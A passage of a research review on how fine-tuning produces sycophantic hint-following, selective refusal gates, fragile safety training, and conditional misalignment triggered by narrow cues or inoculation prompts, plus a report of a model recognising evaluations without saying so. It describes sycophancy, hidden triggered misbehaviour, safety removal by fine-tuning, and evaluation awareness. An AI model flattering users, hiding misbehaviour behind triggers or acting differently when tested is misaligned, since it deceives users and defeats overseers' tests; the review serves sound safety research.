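The four kinds of hint share most of these heads. When the researchers selected heads using only three of the kinds, swapping those heads still reversed 60 to 98% of the flips for the fourth kind in the two models tested. The swaps are good evidence for a gate that responds to several kinds of hint, but they don't show when the gate arose.

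To help answer that question, Gupta and colleagues copied weights from the base model into the tuned model. They replaced the query and output weights of six heads, three that attend mostly to the hinted option's letter and three that pass the effect on. If fine-tuning had built hint-following into those weights, the copy should have reduced it. But the hint-following rate in the supervised Tulu-3 model was 81 to 82% after the copy, compared with 80% before. In Gemma 2 2B, it was 95 to 99%, compared with 100% before.

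This test leaves out changes that reach the heads from earlier layers. If the tuned model's state is h_ref + Δ and W_Q is the base model's query matrix, the copied head computes the query

W_Q(h_ref + Δ) = W_Q h_ref + W_Q Δ

The copy undoes any change to W_Q but leaves Δ in place. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that patching activations between models shows where information takes effect, which may not be where training changed the weights.

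A control experiment suggests that much of the change does come from earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues copied weights from the supervised Tulu-3 model into the base model and tested the result in chat format:

| Copied into the base model | Hint-following rate | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 3% |
| MLPs of the first two layers | 57% | 22% |
| All of the first 12 layers | 90% | 72% |
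| Supervised model, for comparison | 80% | 74% |

The heads that Gupta and colleagues identified in Llama are all in layers above the 12 copied ones. Once the lower layers came from the tuned model, the model could follow hints using the base model's own upper layers. I find this stronger evidence for an inherited mechanism than the copy that had no effect, because a null result could also mean that other heads had taken over.

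Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check on Llama 3.1 8B in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They separated early heads that carry the user's stated opinion from later heads that retrieve the answer. The base and tuned models shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest retrieval heads. The tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. For the retrieval heads, the averages were almost identical. The base model was given plain text and the tuned model was given chat format, so format may account for part of the increase, though a general effect of format should have changed the retrieval heads too.

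### Training without any hints

If the base model already has the heads, it may need little training to use them in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the Llama base model for only 50 steps, using 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a hint. The hint-following rate rose to 86–94% across three random samples of these examples, and was 81–91% with samples of 200 coding examples. The rate was 80% for the supervised Tulu-3 model, which had trained on 939,000 examples.

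These rates come from questions on which Meta's tuned Llama had flipped, so they favour hint-following. The lightly trained models also answered only 48 to 54% of these questions correctly without hints, compared with 73% for the supervised model, which may have made them more likely to follow hints. But on questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, susceptibility after 200 examples matched the supervised model's, at 0.47.

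The lightly trained models seem to use the same heads as Meta's model. Gupta and colleagues patched those eight heads in the lightly trained models and reversed 54 to 73% of the flips after generic training and 37 to 58% after training on code. Patching random heads reversed at most 4%. The training data contained no hints, so following them appears to be a side effect of learning to act as an assistant.

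The base model can start following hints in chat format without any change to its weights. When eight generic dialogue turns preceded the question, the hint-following rate rose from 22% to 69%. Gupta and colleagues then compared these turns with the same text written as question-and-answer pairs without chat roles. On 41 hinted prompts whose questions the model answered correctly in both formats, it changed its answer 19 times with the chat turns and never with the question-and-answer pairs. This suggests that the dialogue format matters, although the 41 prompts came from only 11 questions and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison.

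### One vector for every question

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a constant vector could replace supervised fine-tuning. They averaged the activation difference between the supervised and base models at the last token of multiple-choice prompts without hints, then added this average to the base model's activations at layer 12.

| Model | Hint-following rate | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|
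| Base | 18% | not reported |
| Base with a random vector | 18% | not reported |
| Base with the average difference | 87% | 40% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78% | 79% |

The vector reproduces the tendency to follow misleading hints better than the ability to answer questions. It recovers 115% of the increase in hint-following but leaves accuracy at about half the supervised model's level.

Low accuracy can't explain the whole effect. Out of 100 questions, the steered model would answer 40 correctly without a hint and choose the hinted option on 87 with one. It chooses a different option on only 13, so at least 27 of the 40 correct answers (68%) must have changed to the hinted one. The same reasoning gives at least 72% for the supervised model. The vector therefore makes the model abandon answers it would otherwise get right, but these lower bounds don't show which model switches more often.

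The test covers 120 prompts, 45 of which share their question with a prompt used to compute the vector. None of the prompts used to compute the vector included a hint, so the vector can't contain which option the user will suggest. The base model's attention heads presumably supply that information from the prompt, as in the backdoor that Wang and colleagues produced with a constant vector.

The change isn't constant across all kinds of text, however. The average difference on generic, non-multiple-choice prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the multiple-choice vector, but it raised hint-following only to 28%, so the component it lacks apparently matters a great deal. The results support a shift shared by multiple-choice questions at the answer position, but they don't give a value for the constant share s even there.

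### Swapping attention between training stages

After supervised fine-tuning, susceptibility also rose between DPO and the end of reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of those increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, but reinforcement learning had changed its weights 45 times less than the 8-billion-parameter model's. The increases were modest, at most 0.12, and confidence on the questions without hints did not reliably fall.

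The training recipe also affects the outcome. Meta's own assistant, tuned from the same Llama base model, had a susceptibility about 0.15 lower than the final Tulu-3 model's on matched questions.

To find what had changed between DPO and reinforcement learning, Gupta and colleagues ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and recorded how much attention each token paid to every other token. They then reran one checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the hinted letter. Everything else came from the receiving model. If S is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

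M = (S_swapped − S_receiver) / (S_donor − S_receiver)

For example, if the receiver starts at 0.20, the donor is at 0.27 and the swap gives 0.25, M is 0.05/0.07, or about 0.71.

The table gives M in both directions, first with the reinforcement-learning checkpoint as the receiver and then with the DPO checkpoint:

| Taken from the other checkpoint | Tulu-3 8B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns, six middle layers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
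| Queries only, same layers | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| One fixed query shift per layer | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.23, 0.24 |
| Attention patterns, layers of the letter-reading heads | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |

The swap in the middle layers moves most of the difference between the checkpoints, whichever one receives it, and leaves correct answers to questions without hints unchanged. These results are for "I think the answer is B" hints, with 57 questions for Tulu-3 and 54 for OLMo-2. On two kinds of hint that the researchers hadn't used to find the heads, M ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 in the three cases where the checkpoints differed measurably.

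The fixed query shift comes closest here to testing whether reinforcement learning added an offset. For each middle layer, Gupta and colleagues averaged the difference between the two checkpoints' queries at the last token, then applied that average to every new question. In Tulu-3, this worked as well as swapping the actual queries. In OLMo-2, it had less than half the swap's effect and missed the threshold of 0.3 the researchers had set in advance. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened the mechanism through a nearly constant change in Tulu-3 and a more variable one in OLMo-2. The OLMo-2 result could also mean that changes at earlier tokens matter, since the average came only from the last token.

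### The control that failed

A swap that changes behaviour doesn't show that the chosen layers are special, because replacing attention in other layers might do the same. Gupta and colleagues had set a rule that the middle layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control set. Tulu-3 failed this test because two random sets of layers moved 63 to 74% of the difference, about as much as the middle layers.

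Both sets happened to include layer 17, which contains the main head that passes the hint's effect towards the answer. Swapping layer 17 alone moved 64 to 68% of the difference, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved 88 to 89%. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets per model that avoided all the layers they had linked to the habit. None of these moved as much as 30% of the difference in either direction.

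The new controls are good evidence that the effect doesn't come from disturbing attention in general. But Gupta and colleagues noticed the role of layer 17 only after the first controls, and tested it on the same questions, so they chose the explanation partly to fit the data. They list 13 preset rules that their results failed to meet, recorded in a project log without external timestamps. A fairer test would use a new pair of checkpoints, with layer 17's counterpart identified beforehand.

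A model assembled from two checkpoints can behave in ways that neither original does. *Represented but misread* (2026) inserted states from a supervised Apertus model into its base model. On the measure it used, the base model scored 0.43 and the supervised model −0.04, but one combination scored −0.48, far below both. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) therefore inserts the same late layers after the base model's early layers and after the tuned model's, and compares their effects. In the attention swaps, M values below 1 and similar results in both directions make such an artefact less likely but don't rule it out.

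### A constant change that switches on an existing gate

The results fit a two-part mechanism. Supervised tuning shifts the model's state in a similar way on every multiple-choice question in chat format. Attention heads formed during pretraining then combine this shift with the prompt and, if the prompt contains a hint, move the answer towards the hinted option. Later training can strengthen the effect by changing attention in the layers that feed those heads. Δ(x) could therefore be nearly constant at layer 12 and depend strongly on the hint a few layers later, even though fine-tuning didn't create the gate.

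The gate is easiest to see in the base models. When Gupta and colleagues scaled the middle layers' attention to the hint from zero to four times its normal strength, susceptibility in the Llama base model rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.23. In OLMo-2, it rose from 0.02 to 0.34, then fell slightly at the highest setting.

Yao and colleagues' results also suggest that the tuned models inherited much of their response to hints from the base models, which already gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In ten such comparisons, each covering five pairs of base and released models and four sets of questions, the base and released models agreed on the direction of the difference in 196 of 200 cases.

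But post-training seems to change which questions a model gives in on, not just how much it gives in overall. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. They gave each model a moral question and a prewritten answer, then had the user disagree. In most lines, the tendency to give in was present before post-training, but the base model's behaviour predicted little about which questions would make the released model give in most. For the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3, predicting from its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a model tuned differently from the same base removed 19%.

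A constant shift that raised every response by a similar amount would have preserved more of the base model's pattern. Huang and Cai's results suggest that fine-tuning changes which inputs open the gate, as well as how strongly the gate acts. The results don't contradict the two-part account, because Huang and Cai used a different task and a constant vector can have uneven effects after passing through a network.

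### Beyond multiple-choice answers

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to measure whether a model follows misleading hints, but they may exaggerate the role of trust in the user. Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning a letter, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Some of the attention heads may therefore respond to the letter itself. Gupta and colleagues' measure of attention to the hinted letter has a related weakness, because a head may attend to that letter when the model is already about to choose it.

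The eight-head result also doesn't carry over well to questions that require a written answer. On open trivia questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, patching the heads in Gemma 2 2B reversed 16% of flips, compared with 1 to 7% for random sets of heads. In Llama, patching reversed 4 of 56 flips, only one more than the best random set.

Chen and colleagues found more overlap between tasks. In Llama, eight of the ten early heads with the largest effects on multiple-choice questions were also in the top ten on open trivia questions. The two findings are compatible, because a head can rank highly on both tasks without reversing many written answers. The two teams also selected different heads. In Llama, Gupta and colleagues reversed 10 flips by patching only the heads that pass the effect on, which was more than they reversed by patching the whole set.

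The mechanism is less clearly inherited when the user objects without suggesting another answer, as in "Are you sure?" Patching the heads that Gupta and colleagues identified reversed 75% of the resulting retractions in Gemma but 44% in Llama, below their preset target of 50%. Chen and colleagues found that only four of the ten most important early heads for this kind of objection were also among the top ten for a stated opinion.

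Yao and colleagues found that most base models kept their answers under such an objection, while every tuned model they could compare changed its answer more often than its base. In Tulu-3, this increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Repeating the weight copies and constant-vector test on these objections would show whether fine-tuning built a new gate for them or, as with hints, supplied the input that an existing gate needed.

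## What the distinction implies for claims about robustness

Safety training is robust if its effects persist when something changes, such as the wording of a request or the model's weights. Offsets and gates lead to different predictions about whether the effects will persist.

If safety training added a constant offset, the change should appear on ordinary prompts, so even a small test can detect it. It should also affect harmless requests, perhaps by making the model refuse some of them. Subtracting one vector should undo the change, as Raina and colleagues claim for DPO.

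A gate can leave responses to harmless requests unchanged, but it fails on inputs that should trigger it and don't. If the gate produces bad behaviour, tests will miss that behaviour unless they include the trigger.

Not all of these predicted results show which mechanism produced them. A constant vector can also produce conditional behaviour, as in the backdoor of Wang and colleagues, and projecting out everything that changed along one direction can remove a gate as well as an offset. The evidence points to an offset only if subtracting a fixed vector works when checked prompt by prompt.

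### Uniform and selective refusal

Conditional activation steering shows how much selectivity a gate can add. Lee and colleagues compared the same refusal vector with and without a condition on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they hadn't used to build the vectors. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Model | No vector | Vector always added | Vector added on condition |
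|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 / 0 | 100 / 96 | 91 / 2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46 / 1 | 77 / 46 | 70 / 2 |
| OLMo 7B | 53 / 5 | 93 / 90 | 86 / 6 |
| Zephyr 7B | 36 / 0 | 99 / 95 | 88 / 7 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19 / 1 | 98 / 92 | 83 / 2 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 26 / 2 | 99 / 99 | 83 / 3 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81 / 3 | 84 / 81 | 87 / 3 |

The uniform vector made the models refuse between 46% and 99% of harmless prompts. Adding the condition reduced this to between 2% and 7%. In six of the seven models, it also made the refusal rate on harmful prompts 7 to 16 percentage points lower than with the uniform vector, presumably because the condition was not met for those prompts.

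This was a fairly easy test of selectivity. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions from one dataset, and the harmful ones came from another. Lee and colleagues built the condition vector from the same two sources, so it may partly detect differences in style or subject. The software also checks the condition only once, when the model reads the prompt, so it can't react to harm that first appears in the answer.

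Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, extended the comparison to weight changes. They used matched harmful and harmless prompts to find the components most involved in refusal, and on that basis selected under 5% of the model's weights. They then trained those weights in two copies of the model, one to refuse harmful requests and one to comply, and added the difference between the copies to the original model. The table averages their results over six models and five kinds of request, such as help with crime or requests for legal advice.

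| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 1% |
| Uniform vector | 73% | 43% |
| Conditional vector | 60% | 10% |
| Unrestricted weight change | 64% | 14% |
| Weight change restricted to selected components | 62% | 4% |

The restricted weight change is selective without a separate check for harm because a fixed weight change can act as a gate, as in a rank-one LoRA adapter. Kasliwal and colleagues chose the settings of the competing methods heuristically, so the ranking of the selective methods is uncertain. The averages also don't show some failures, such as the one for crime in Llama 3.2 1B, where the conditional vector gave exactly the same refusal rates as the uniform one, as if every prompt had met the condition.

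### Prompts close to the boundary

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are a harder test. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) started with 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours had the same structure as the request, and five reused its harmful words.

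The table compares a uniform refusal vector with three selective methods, averaging results over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The selective methods are the conditional vector of Lee and colleagues, AdaSteer, which varies the vector's strength according to a signal of harmfulness, and AlphaSteer, which learns a change meant not to affect ordinary inputs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

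| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours refused | Change in MMLU score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 0 |
| Uniform vector | 90% | 48% | −16 |
| Conditional vector | 73% | 20% | −1 |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 17% | −6 |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 10% | −7 |

The selective methods again affected fewer harmless requests, but the conditional vector still affected 20%, well above the 2% to 7% that Lee and colleagues found with everyday instructions. The closer match between harmful and harmless prompts probably explains much of the increase, though the models and settings also differ.

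General capability tests can miss this damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the conditional vector lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but raised refusals of harmless neighbours from 3% to 29%. With AlphaSteer, the same model mostly refused harmless prompts that had the structure of a harmful request, but seldom refused those that only shared its words. A gate can therefore respond to the form of a request as well as its content.

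The results without steering show the opposite problem. The models refused 18% to 40% of the prompts in these harmful sets, although every set grew out of a request that the model had answered. Rewording sometimes made the model refuse, so one refusal is weak evidence of how it will treat the same request phrased differently. Frank likewise found that the measured refusal gate weakens when the form of the input changes.

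### Selectivity within an answer

A gate can also act on only some tokens. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts telling them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered the models back towards honesty or compassion. One method added a fixed vector at every token, while two others acted only on tokens whose state fell below a threshold along the relevant direction.

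All three methods largely restored the desired behaviour. The uniform vector reduced general capabilities the most and caused the most repetition in long conversations. One of the gated methods also reduced capabilities when it steered Llama towards honesty, because the model's states on ordinary text lay near or below the threshold, and a gate that opens on ordinary text has much the same side effects as an offset.

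Tuning a uniform vector carefully may not prevent side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chose a layer, then chose a strength while checking its effect on a set of capabilities, and fixed both before the final tests. The vector could still damage capabilities outside that set.

Herbster and colleagues also tested their honesty vector on a Llama model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on an honesty benchmark from 56% to 46%, and the two gated methods raised it to 79% and 75%. So the honesty direction still worked after fine-tuning, but because the scores rose well above the original 56%, they don't show that fine-tuning had moved the model along that direction.

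### Low rank does not mean shallow

Safety training is shallow, as the term is used here, if a small disturbance or a little further training undoes it. A low-rank change isn't necessarily shallow, because the number of directions it uses doesn't determine how far the model moves along them. For example, a rank-one change that puts harmful requests 10 units past the threshold for refusal is harder to reverse than a change spread over ten directions that puts them 1 unit past it.

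*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links the fragility of refusal to low rank. Fine-tuning safety-trained models on only 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers from near zero to as much as 86%. In a model trained to answer science questions, the same amount of fine-tuning lowered accuracy on those questions by only about 10%.

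To explain the difference, they measured how sensitive the correct output was to small changes in the weights. For refusals, 49% of this sensitivity lay along the leading directions, compared with 27% for science answers. By another measure, the rank was about 8 for refusals and 11 for science answers.

I don't think these figures show that low rank caused the collapse, because both abilities had a low rank and only refusal collapsed. Guo and colleagues also took these measurements before safety training, so the figures describe the model's sensitivity to changes, not the change that safety training made. The two abilities differed more after the harmless fine-tuning, when the greatest sensitivity in one matrix of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers. The larger increase may have contributed to the collapse or only accompanied it.

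A few safety examples also restored the refusals, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the success rate of harmful requests by 50% without any training. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance had become stronger. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing, while leaving much of the recognition intact.

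*LoX* (2025) provides evidence that low-rank weight changes can differ in robustness, so low rank does not by itself imply fragility. It kept only the largest pieces of the weight change from safety training. Three pieces per matrix were enough to block all the harmful test requests in most models, and six were enough in a Llama model trained on 65,600 safety examples. Models trained on more safety data withstood later fine-tuning better. Rank may still play some role, since that Llama model's change had a higher rank. *LoX* also proposes making safety more robust by moving the weights further in the directions of these largest pieces.

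Rank matters more directly when an attacker removes a single refusal direction from the model's activations. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with more varied openings can raise the rank and weaken this attack. If refusal uses several directions, removing one leaves the others. The same model may still be vulnerable to further fine-tuning or a reworded request.

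Safety training doesn't always produce low-rank weight changes either. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that the changes from full fine-tuning on refusals were relatively high-rank in most layers. It still proposes a low-rank update, in order to interfere less with the model's ability to reason.

A gate can also be narrow in the sense that the model's activations ordinarily vary little along it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that OLMo-3's activations varied less along the refusal direction than along at least 90% of the random directions used for comparison. An investigator who looks only at the main directions of variation could therefore miss the gate. But we can't infer from its narrowness how large a disturbance would be needed to disable it.

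### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

A gate can make a model look safer than it is. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples:

- mixing the bad examples with good ones
- training on good examples afterwards
- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour appropriate or expected

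The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question, then repeated the test with cues from the training data. The table shows the results for the first two remedies and for a related dataset in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

| Training | Model | Trigger | Misaligned without trigger | Misaligned with trigger |
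|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% ordinary recipes | GPT-4o | Question mentions fishing, seafood or the sea | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Request to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Request to answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | Request to answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
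| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Prompt says the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The triggers are narrow, but they set off misaligned behaviour beyond the subject of the training data. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip, which had nothing to do with recipes. It gave none to the matching message about a road trip.

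Mixing in ordinary chat examples hid the misalignment from the standard test. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on that test, compared with 25% when the prompt also requested a Python string. This makes sense given the training loss, which rises on the ordinary chat examples if every answer shifts towards misbehaviour, but not if the model misbehaves only in a coding context. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* likewise reports that mixing in unrelated data removed most of the constant activation shift in its models.

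The evidence that the conditional misbehaviour withstands later training is much weaker. The 0.41% in the table is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 with the trigger, across three training runs. Later training removed nearly all of the conditional misbehaviour, but some probably remained, because this rate is about ten times the rate without the trigger and the original model gave no misaligned answers in this test.

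The effect also depends on the model. Training on insecure code for teaching purposes produced a clear effect in GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the teaching prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also found conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 after mixing and after later training.

### Inoculation prompts as triggers

With inoculation prompting, the added instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model misbehaved less on the standard test, but harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought the misbehaviour back. Misbehaviour rates reached 31% across the experiments with this model. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on versions trained on secure code.

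Another experiment shows how hard it can be to guess a trigger. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. The questions for those 90 answers all included a distinctive formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its answers when that formatting was present. The researchers then trained ten versions with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When there was no system prompt, seven of them claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers.

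With the inoculation prompt, however, the rate was nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the training run. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close variants of it acted as triggers. These results show that triggers can be unpredictable, but not how often they are.

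Developers may use inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt present, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own answers also removed the effect of the harmless and opposite prompts they tried. It helped DeepSeek-V3.1 too, but not Qwen3-32B.

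Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate with the inoculation prompt was 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning, 6.3% after training on responses with the reasoning removed, and 3.1% when the reasoning was included. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates both unconditional and conditional misbehaviour, and that the remedies mainly reduce the unconditional part. This fits their results, but they measured only behaviour, which doesn't show whether the conditional part comes from a gate or a constant vector. In either case, a tester who never uses the trigger will miss the conditional misbehaviour.

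### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts independently and the model handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for prompts drawn from the same distribution.

Now suppose that the tests never ask for a Python string, while 5% of users' requests do. If the model fails on 22.3% of those requests, as GPT-4o did in the mixing experiment, its failure rate in use is at least

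0.05 × 0.223 ≈ 1.1%

That is eleven times the bound from the clean tests. A sample of 3,000 real requests would contain about 150 for a Python string and about 33 failures, so it would easily expose the problem.

Sampling from actual use works less well when the trigger is rare. If one request in 100,000 contains it, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including even one. The bound on the average failure rate would still be correct, but it would not apply under attack, because someone who knew the trigger could make the model fail every time.

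The number of independent prompts matters too. Sampling 3,000 answers to eight questions bounds the failure rate only for those eight questions. If a tester suspects a particular context, such as code templates, sampling that context separately is better. About 300 tests there without a failure would bound its failure rate at 1%.

The test itself can also act as a cue. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

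### Matching claims to evidence

Even a well-sampled test can measure the wrong behaviour. Frank warns that a model can pass an audit of its refusals while steering its answers towards approved narratives. To detect this, the audit would need to examine the content of the answers too. The table lists the evidence needed to support common claims about robustness.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
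| The model reliably refuses harmful requests | Refusal rates on paraphrases, translations and disguised versions of each request |
| Safety training spares harmless requests | Refusal rates on harmless prompts that share words or structure with harmful ones |
| Safety training added a constant offset | The constant share of Δ(x) at a stated layer and token, on several mixes of prompts that include matched pairs |
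| One vector can undo the training | Subtraction of a fixed vector, with controls of the same length and a prompt-by-prompt comparison with the reference model |
| The safety training is shallow | The smallest disturbance or amount of further training that removes its effects, compared with the effect on another ability |
| Later training removed the misbehaviour | Tests with topics, formats and system prompts from the bad training data, before and after the later training |
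| The model fails on fewer than one request in 1,000 | About 3,000 independent clean tests drawn from the requests that the claim covers |
| The model has no hidden trigger | More than clean tests: searches of the weights and activations can add evidence, but finding nothing doesn't prove the claim |
| Passing a refusal audit shows that the model is aligned | A review of the answers it gives, including their accuracy and omissions, as well as its refusals |
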